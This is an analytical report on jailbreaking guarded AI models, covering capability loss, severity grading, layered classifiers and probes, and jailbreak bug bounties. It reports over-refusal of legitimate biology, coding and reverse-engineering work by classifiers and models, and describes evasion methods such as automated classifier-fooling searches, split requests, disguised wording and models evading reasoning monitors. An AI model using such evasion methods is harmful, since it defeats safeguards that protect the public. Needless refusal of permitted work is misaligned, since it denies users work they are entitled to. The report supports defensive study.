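Nearly two-thirds of the average loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning problems. Without them, the average loss would be about 3.5%. On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 also beat a slightly older model, Sonnet 4.5, running without a jailbreak. An attacker who loses a little quality by jailbreaking a new model may therefore still get better help than an older model would give without a jailbreak.

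This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that larger Llama models lost about as much quality as smaller ones. But the two teams used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues used attacks that don't need another AI model to write them, which excluded the rewriting attacks that had reduced quality the most in 2025. Many of the attacks they did use required the model to decode the request, which stronger models do better. In a sample of transcripts, the quality of a model's answer closely tracked how well it had decoded the request. The newer result is therefore good evidence that strong models can handle disguised requests, but weaker evidence that every kind of jailbreak has stopped reducing quality.

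Quality matters only if the request gets through, and most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers. One elaborate code got through on between 52% and 92% of attempts, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The best attack used an automated search to find text that misled the classifier. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got through on 92% to 100% of attempts, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum reasoning. For an attacker who can carry out that search, the work of jailbreaking counts toward S, and q barely falls.

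It is less clear how much jailbreaks reduce performance on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues also gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, set up as an agent that could use tools and pass work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the single questions. The losses ranged from under 2% to about 76%. The researchers call this result preliminary. They had adapted the attacks for agents, but a more skilled attacker might adapt them better and lose less performance. The agents also often stopped using the code they were supposed to use, which a real monitor would have noticed. Nikolić and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, showed little loss on multi-step tasks, but it tested only one jailbreak.

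Some extra loss is expected over a long project simply because errors compound. On GPQA Diamond, jailbreaking cut the accuracy of Opus 4.6 from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative loss of 5.5%. If a project needed ten answers of that difficulty, all correct at the first attempt, the chance of success would fall from 45% to 26%, a relative loss of 43%. If an attack lowered accuracy by only 2% in relative terms, the loss over ten answers would be about 18%.

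The same calculation applies to open weights. A stripped model that keeps 90% of its accuracy on each question, the limit that Hossain and colleagues allowed in their tampering tests, is only 35% as likely as the original to get ten in a row right. Values of q from single questions therefore overstate how reliable both routes are for multi-step tasks, unless the attacker can catch and correct the errors.

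Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. This is a credible conclusion from Anthropic, which was testing its own models, because it removes a possible argument for their safety. But they tested only Claude models, and only on harmless questions. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and nobody has shown how much capability those lose when they are jailbroken and used for a complete misuse project.

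### Scoring severity

A universal jailbreak of a weak model may matter less than a narrow jailbreak of a strong one, so companies have begun to grade jailbreaks by more than their breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers for hacking deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. In its grading, a minor jailbreak unlocks requests in this margin, or ambiguous requests beyond it, but not clearly dangerous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

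Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June 2026 to be minor. A wider margin makes a bypass more likely to be minor but also produces more false positives.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking, and published it in July 2026. The scale has four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in using AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique.

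Graders add up the scores to reach a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If there is no capability gain, scoring stops at CJS-0. Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique produced one very dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness.

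Unreliability lowers the score for ease of weaponization when the user needs many retries, and for capability gain when it takes an expert to tell the model's good outputs from its bad ones. This distinction fits the difference between a refusal, which anyone can see, and a wrong answer, which a novice may miss.

Capability gain applies the idea of marginal risk to a single jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

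In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, and Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describe a version that keeps Anthropic's four criteria and moving baseline but renames three of the criteria and scores each from 0 to 3.

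| Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | Scores 0 if | Scores 3 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Existing models or tools do as well | The model attacks about as capably as one without safeguards |
| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | It works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it | It works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
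| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the first two criteria under severity and the last two under likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has more influence on the rating because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Its top score requires performance close to that of an unguarded model, or a q near 1. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

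Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how this works. The first is a trick that anyone can copy from a forum post, and it works immediately. It gets a model to write a working attack on one old flaw that free tools can already exploit. The second takes a large automated search to find and an expert to steer. It lets a model look for unknown flaws and write malware about as well as it could without safeguards.

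| | Capability gain | Capability scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Costly method | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The two methods should get different ratings despite their equal sums. The public trick adds no capability, so it belongs at the bottom of the Forum's scale and would be CJS-0 under Anthropic's draft. The costly method should rate much higher because its capability gain sets a minimum rating. If someone posted that method online with software that let a novice run it, both likelihood scores would rise to 3 and the sum to 12.

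The Forum's four scores overlap with the quantities in the cost formula. Ease of discovery mostly relates to S, and ease of deployment mostly to u. Capability scope affects N because it affects how many projects a jailbreak can serve. N also depends on how soon the provider patches the jailbreak, which none of the four scores covers. The scores also leave out how many companies' models the jailbreak works on, which 0DIN counts.

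The moving baseline also complicates any comparison with open weights. If a developer published an unguarded model as good at hacking as its closed one, jailbreaks of the closed model would score zero on capability gain, even though its safeguards had not changed. A low score can mean that a jailbreak achieves little or that attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have reason to play down the serious ones. They welcomed Anthropic's draft scale. A published scale lets outsiders check a grade against the rules, but only if they can see what the jailbreak did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that people who report weapons-related jailbreaks through the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes must sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission.

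## How input and output classifiers raise the cost of an attack

Classifiers run on the provider's computers, so they protect only the closed release of a model.

### One request through a guarded service

Suppose someone asks a closed model for code that breaks into a company's remote-access software. An input classifier first reads the request and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate is above the provider's threshold, the service blocks the request. Otherwise the request reaches the model, which may refuse because of its training.

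If the model starts to answer, more screens can run while it writes. Some check the reasoning that many models write out before their final answer. Others, called probes, are small calculations that check the model's internal activity for signs of harm. An output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can stop it mid-sentence. Providers combine and order these screens in different ways.

When a screen flags a request, the provider can return nothing or pass the request to a weaker model. With Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user about the block and passes the request to another Claude model, which was Opus 4.8 for hacking in June 2026 and Opus 5 for biology in August. Harmless users still get a competent answer, so the company can block more requests. Attackers also get an answer, but the weaker model's abilities and refusals limit it, so how much usefulness they retain (q) depends on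 the gap between the two models.

To get the full model's help, an attacker needs one input that passes every layer. The request has to look harmless to the input classifier but stay clear enough for the model to understand, and the answer has to look harmless to the output classifier but stay useful to the attacker. Disguises that meet these requirements can make the model less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The model scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Zhu and colleagues found that newer models handle disguised requests better, so disguises may soon stop reducing accuracy.

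Multiple layers also make a working disguise take longer to find, especially if attackers can't tell which layer stopped them. If each of three layers lets through 1 in 100 disguises, independently of the others, an attacker who learns only that a request failed needs about a million tries on average to find one that passes all three. An attacker who can see which layer blocked the request, and can fix that problem without undoing earlier work, needs about 300. Telling users why they were blocked is fair to the harmless ones, but it also gives attackers some information about which layer stopped them.

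### Why the failure rates can't simply be multiplied

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack that gets through one will probably hit the next. This works only if the holes are in different places. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

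Classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share some blind spots. Attackers make the problem worse by searching for requests that every layer misses, rather than sending a random sample.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Two classifiers that read text, one about three times the size of the other, tended to give high scores to the same attempts. A probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's scores did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped many more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although a probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers chose how much weight to give each score using the same attempts they tested on, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

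The probe probably helps because it reads the model's internal activity. A disguised request may get past a classifier that reads only text, but the model has to interpret the request before it can answer, and the meaning may be detectable in that activity.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers mostly on invented examples. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals.

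A model without refusal training writes requests covering every item on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent further attacks. They add ordinary harmless material from contractors and train the classifiers on all of it. The company can edit the list and generate new examples to cover a new danger or to stop blocking a harmless subject.

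The input classifier reads the whole request. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. During testing, a fault in the stopping mechanism let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested what each safeguard contributed by replaying a sample of testers' attempts with different safeguards switched on. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

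| Safeguards switched on | Attempts that succeeded | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 16% | – |
| Refusal training | About 14% | 7 in 8 still succeed |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 1 in 7 still succeed |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 1 in 4 still succeed |

The rates in the last column can be multiplied (16% × 7/8 × 1/7 × 1/4 = 0.5%) because each one covers only attacks that had passed the earlier layers. The output classifier let through 1 in 4 of the attacks that the other layers had missed, but it might have done much better on a fresh sample. Even with no safeguards, only 16% of attempts succeeded, probably because testers had reworded their requests so heavily that the answers no longer contained what they wanted.

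Refusal training is the only one of these layers that would come with published weights, and it stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that got past it. This is direct evidence that a closed release can be harder to misuse, but the figures overstate how much harder, because they include all the attempts that testers abandoned, and a determined attacker keeps going. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 500 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one useful answer.

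The prototype was also far too strict for practical use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. In automated tests using jailbreaks kept out of its training data, 86% of attempts succeeded against refusal training alone and under 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. The 5% can't be compared with the prototype's 0.5% because these tests used different attacks and required less detail for an answer to count as a success.

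The practical version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable in chemistry. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

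### The 2026 version

The first design read inputs and outputs separately, which created two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to word its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This worked better but needed 50% more computing. They then added a first classifier that needed less computing and passed only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the combined one. In the final design, a probe does the first screening.

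The probe's calculation is simple. At each token, the model's internal layers produce a long list of numbers, a, and the probe computes

estimated chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)

The weights w, learned in training, set how much each number in a counts. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds very little computation.

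Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. They also gave the most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most harmful, because some harmful answers begin exactly like harmless ones. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the shared opening as a sign of harm.

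In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier. The system then decided using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Running the classifier only on flagged exchanges saves a lot of computing, but an attacker who gets past the probe also avoids the classifier. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting the probe to flag many more exchanges than the system would ultimately refuse, about 110 times as many in this trial.

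The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing, relative to the first design | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
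| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a full one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and full classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the classifiers need less computation. The percentages compare the designs with each other, not with the computation needed to run the model. If the first design added about as much as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final one would add less than 1%, and a provider would have little reason to leave classifiers off.

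There is weaker evidence that the final design is harder to break. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. But the target questions, the rewards for testers and the guarded models varied across the tests.

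False positives also fell less than the paper's main comparison suggests. That comparison is between the final design's 0.05% and the 0.38% reported for the first design in 2025. In the newer measurements, the first design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

Blocking even 0.05% of requests produces many mistakes. A hypothetical service with ten million requests a day would block 5,000 of them. If ten came from people trying to build weapons and the classifier caught them all, the other 4,990 would be false positives. These would also be spread unevenly across subjects. If biology made up 1% of requests and all the false positives were biology requests, the service would block about one biology request in 20.

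### What automated attacks do to the cost

Experts using automated tools have found universal jailbreaks even against leading classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that these include the third design in the table. As a result, the effort an attack takes depends much more on how many times the attacker needs a new bypass.

Someone who works by hand pays for each new jailbreak in hours of effort. Someone who automates the search pays a large sum once to build the tool and a smaller sum each time they run it. If the tool costs T to build and R to run, and the attacker needs M bypasses over time, the search cost per bypass is

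S = T/M + R

The first row of the table below is the earlier invented example of a well-guarded service, where a bypass lasts two projects and running costs are $1,000 a project. Suppose a tool costs $30,000 to build and $2,000 to run, and each bypass it finds also lasts two projects.

| Attacker | Search cost per bypass (S) | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | $18,000 | $10,000 |
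| Builds the tool for one bypass | $32,000 | $17,000 |
| Builds the tool for ten bypasses | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Gets the tool from someone else for free | $2,000 | $2,000 |

With these figures, automation is worthwhile for a criminal group that plans to keep going, but not for someone who wants to do only one or two things. If anyone publishes the tool, automation becomes worthwhile for everyone who can use it. The same classifiers can therefore take a lot of work to beat the first time and much less afterwards.

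An automated search for jailbreaks may remain difficult to run, because it can take many attempts, and blocked attempts can expose the attacker's account. Providers can also search for weaknesses in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company improved its safeguards for GPT-5.6 against universal jailbreaks it had found through intensive automated red-teaming.

### The safety margin on Fable 5

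Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models.

The margin works because attackers often disguise a dangerous request as legitimate work. If the service also blocks that kind of work, the disguise fails. The attacker then has to disguise the request as something further from what they want, which will probably make the answer less useful.

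Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups. It aims to block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, because they help attackers far more than defenders. It also aims to block "high-risk dual use", such as writing code to exploit a flaw or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do these things every day, but Anthropic blocks them because it doesn't yet have good enough controls to limit access. Most of the margin is in the "low-risk dual use" group, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.

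The fourth group, "benign use", covers debugging, installing patches and reverse engineering malware. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any of this, but some of it falls within the margin. Closed models blocked reverse engineering work at Hugging Face. After Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 to stop one reported bypass, the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

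The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. So people who asked about their medical test results or biology homework often got an answer from a weaker model.

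In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model, Opus 5, fell by about 85%. This mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

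These subjects are hard to separate from weapons work because the same experiment can serve both. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Narrowing the margin also gives attackers more kinds of permitted requests to imitate. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

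Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers also objected to the limits on Fable 5's help with AI research, while other users praised the model. Publishing the weights would remove all these restrictions for legitimate users as well as attackers. A virologist who can't use the best available model for virology loses a great deal, but overall refusal rates understate this harm because most people rarely ask about the blocked subjects.

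### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI uses similar layers. Cunningham and colleagues write that its 2025 systems have a quick filter that flags sensitive topics, such as biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute and runs only on the flagged conversations. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt instead.

OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra, the closed model it released in September 2026, with trained refusals, classifiers, and analysis of past use. Some of the classifiers monitor the model's internal activity. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of hacking requests.

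In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what appear to be tests of the same kind, which measure the model without the classifiers that surround it in use. AI models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the comparison favours Astra. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise particular attacks.

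These results can't be compared with Anthropic's to tell which service is harder to break. Anthropic's two papers measure how much protection classifiers add to a model, while the OpenAI figures measure how well a model resists attacks without them. The OpenAI figures therefore provide little evidence about the value of keeping Astra's weights private.

Astra's safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that they would do so more at launch than it ultimately intends, sometimes in work with no obvious connection to security. The model's own training adds to the problem by making it refuse some legitimate questions. Scientists wrote 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures that they had used in their own work. Astra scored 48% on them, or 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, so it refused about 15% of the questions.

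OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, mainly to catch it exceeding its authority rather than to catch malicious users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring takes significant computing power, and models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. The evidence for this evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. A jailbreak could perhaps include the same instruction, so a provider shouldn't rely only on reading a model's reasoning to prevent misuse.

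The *International AI Safety Report* update notes that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons. But outside tests in July 2026 found large gaps in Google's protection. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts on several companies' models. By their definition, 18 of the random jailbreaks and 231 of the expert ones were universal on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none were universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results can't show whether Google's classifiers missed these attacks or Google had no classifier for the subject.

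### Which subjects the classifiers cover

Developers have put most of their effort into classifiers that guard against biological weapons and hacking. Both Constitutional Classifiers papers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has added separate classifiers for hacking. OpenAI also uses classifiers for biology and hacking.

Protection can vary a lot even among these subjects. Timm and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's model Grok. Using expert-designed attacks, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. For chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking, they found roughly as many or more in the newer version.

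Classifiers cover ordinary crime less thoroughly. Anthropic's hacking classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, or general financial crime such as stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with fraud, but it attributes this to the model's behaviour, which depends on training. For self-harm and violence, OpenAI also has a system that combines warning signs from several conversations.

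Fraud is harder for classifiers because the text often looks innocent. An email asking a customer to confirm a payment may be routine or criminal, depending on who sends it and why. A safety margin wide enough to catch the criminal version would also block a lot of office work. By contrast, few people need help purifying a nerve agent, so a provider can block nearly everything close to that subject and annoy far fewer users.

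An attacker can also split a project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't connect them. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, and it gives its monitoring systems more of that context for high-risk users.

A fraudster using a closed model may therefore face little resistance beyond the model's refusals, which an open model also has until someone removes them. The provider's best chance of stopping the fraudster is to detect the fraud from the account's activity over time.

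## What jailbreak bounties have found and what they can show

AI companies also offer bug bounties to outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and OpenAI up to $50,000. The prize is not a reliable estimate of the search cost S, because breaking the model can cost far more or far less.

### The programmes and their results

Anthropic announced a private bounty in the summer of 2024 and ran it for two months through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, and 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answers on a checklist of details.

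Sharma and colleagues report that none of the 113 submissions answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no submission answered more than five. One submission that at first looked like a universal jailbreak had worked only because of the fault that let text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

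Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its February 2025 post on the demonstration, nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's jailbreak borderline universal, because the entrant had to feed in parts of one answer and rework the method for some questions. The other two used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

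Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a new private bounty in May 2025. Participants tested an updated set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved on to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues give results for the four classifier designs compared in the previous section. The first design guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results probably come from the May bounty.

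OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology since July 2025. In mid-2026, Anthropic set up a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking, after Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to the model's suspension. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the company was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

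The first table below gives the rules and the second gives the results. "Not given" means the organiser's announcements and papers on the programme contain no figure.

| Programme | Dates | Who could enter | Full success | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty | Two months, announced summer 2024 | Invited people, nearly all screened applicants | One method answers ten weapons questions | $15,000 |
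| Anthropic, public demonstration | 3–10 February 2025 | Anyone | One method answers eight chemical-weapons questions | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, later bounties on four designs | From about May 2025 | Invited people | One method answers eight weapons questions | $25,000, later $35,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing biology bounty | Open as of March 2026 | Screened applicants | A new method gets detailed answers to a set of biology questions | $35,000 |
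| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | Vetted applicants and invited testers | One prompt answers ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | Vetted applicants and invited testers | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April to 27 July 2026 | Vetted applicants and invited testers | One prompt answers five biology questions without triggering moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
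| OpenAI, ongoing bounty from GPT-5.6 | From July 2026 | Screened applicants | A universal jailbreak passes a preset biology test | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 hacking | From about July 2026 | Security researchers | Not given | Not given |

| Programme | Participants | Hours | Attempts | Paid out | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty | 183 | About 4,720 | Not given | $95,000 | 0 |
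| Public demonstration | 339 | About 3,700 | Over 300,000 chats | $55,000 | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Not given | Not given | 695,000 | Not given | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Not given | Not given | 226,000 | Not given | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then a full one | Not given | Not given | 569,000 | Not given | 0 at full detail; not given at half |
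| Probe, then probe and full classifier | Not given | About 1,736 | 198,000 | Not given | 0 |
| Anthropic's ongoing biology bounty | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI's four programmes | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Fable 5 hacking programme | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The 4,720 hours are an estimate from usage logs, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. The 339 participants in the demonstration seem to be only those who got past the first question, so more people may have tried. The ongoing biology bounty, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), offers the same top prize and the same kind of free test access that Cunningham and colleagues describe for their two newest designs. Some of the results Cunningham and colleagues report may come from that bounty.

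The definition of success also changed between programmes. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the prompt must not trigger moderation, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. Having fewer questions could make success much more likely. If a jailbreak works on each question 75% of the time, independently, it works on all ten 6% of the time and on all five 24% of the time.

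These announcements don't show whether anyone has won OpenAI's top prize. OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and it was still offering a reward for that model in July, when it doubled the amount (OpenAI, 2026). Perhaps nobody had won by then, or perhaps OpenAI had decided to pay more than one winner.

### What the winners spent and what everyone spent

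Finding a universal jailbreak sometimes took much less work than one might expect from the size of the prize. The four that beat Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers took their finders 27 hours on average, by their own account. At $100 an hour, an invented but plausible rate for a specialist, that is $2,700, about a ninth of the $25,000 prize. The one that beat the second design took 100 hours, or $10,000. The best attack on the newest design took 30 hours and got answers to more than five of the eight questions, but not all of them.

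These figures exclude the time of participants who failed. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the newest design to produce that one attack, which is $174,000 at the same rate. Participants in the public demonstration spent 3,700 hours, or $370,000, to produce one universal jailbreak.

Neither figure equals S for every attacker. Someone who knows they can find a jailbreak in 30 hours will spend 30 hours, but someone no better than the average entrant should expect to spend many more or give up. The totals probably overstate what one organised team would need, because hundreds of people working separately will repeat each other's failed attempts, while a team could share what it learned.

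The small number of successes also makes it hard to compare classifiers. If each participant in the private bounty had a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, all 183 would have failed about 16% of the time. So finding none in the private bounty and one in the demonstration is not good evidence that the private bounty's system was stronger.

### Why an unclaimed prize proves little

People who enter for money compare the likely reward with the value of their time. If P is the prize, p the chance of winning it, h the hours needed and w the value of an hour, it is worth entering only if

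p × P > h × w

Suppose a tester thinks they have a 20% chance of winning $25,000. The attempt is worth at most $5,000 to them, or 50 hours at $100 an hour. If they expect to need 100 hours, they won't try, and the prize may go unclaimed even though S is only $10,000. An unclaimed $25,000 prize therefore doesn't show that S is at least $25,000. Competition makes entering even less attractive when only the first winner gets the full amount.

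These programmes paid poorly for the time people put in. The private bounty's $95,000 included almost $3,000 for answering surveys, and the rest came to just under $20 an hour. The demonstration paid about $15 an hour. Anthropic announced its prizes two days after the demonstration opened, so the first entrants were working for no money. Many of these people must have enjoyed the challenge or wanted the credit, and professionals who wanted to be paid might well have stayed away.

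Vetting also excludes some people. In the private bounty, an AI model scored applicants' answers for skill, effort and ethics, and Anthropic invited the applicants who scored highest. The company most wants to know about the abilities of people who seem likely to misuse answers to weapons questions, but it makes sense not to hand those people a list of such questions.

A contest's result also depends on how long it runs. If the public demonstration had lasted five days, Anthropic would have reported that no one had answered all eight questions. Testers outside a contest may find what its entrants missed. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, reports that FAR.AI found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. Anthropic's bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had closed only days before Opus 4 was released.

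### Reasons to keep a jailbreak secret

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can delay reporting it in the hope of a bigger prize. Anthropic's top prize has risen from $15,000 to $35,000, and a person who found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in May 2026 could have received twice as much by reporting it in late July instead of in May. Waiting is risky, though, because someone else may report the same method or the company may fix the weakness.

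People who find jailbreaks can also take them somewhere other than the company's own bounty. 0DIN, the bug-bounty programme whose scoring scheme appeared earlier, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it already held 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model's suspension made the news. 0DIN benefits from making such jailbreaks seem common, and it does not state their severity, so all 11 could be minor. Anthropic said in a May 2025 report on its safeguards that it pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The prices criminals pay on black markets would be better evidence of S than any prize, because those buyers intend to use the jailbreaks.

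The confidentiality agreement for Anthropic's ongoing bounty gives researchers who want recognition another reason to stay out. It covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, so those who enter may never be able to tell anyone what they found. A researcher whose career depends on publishing may prefer to work without the prize.

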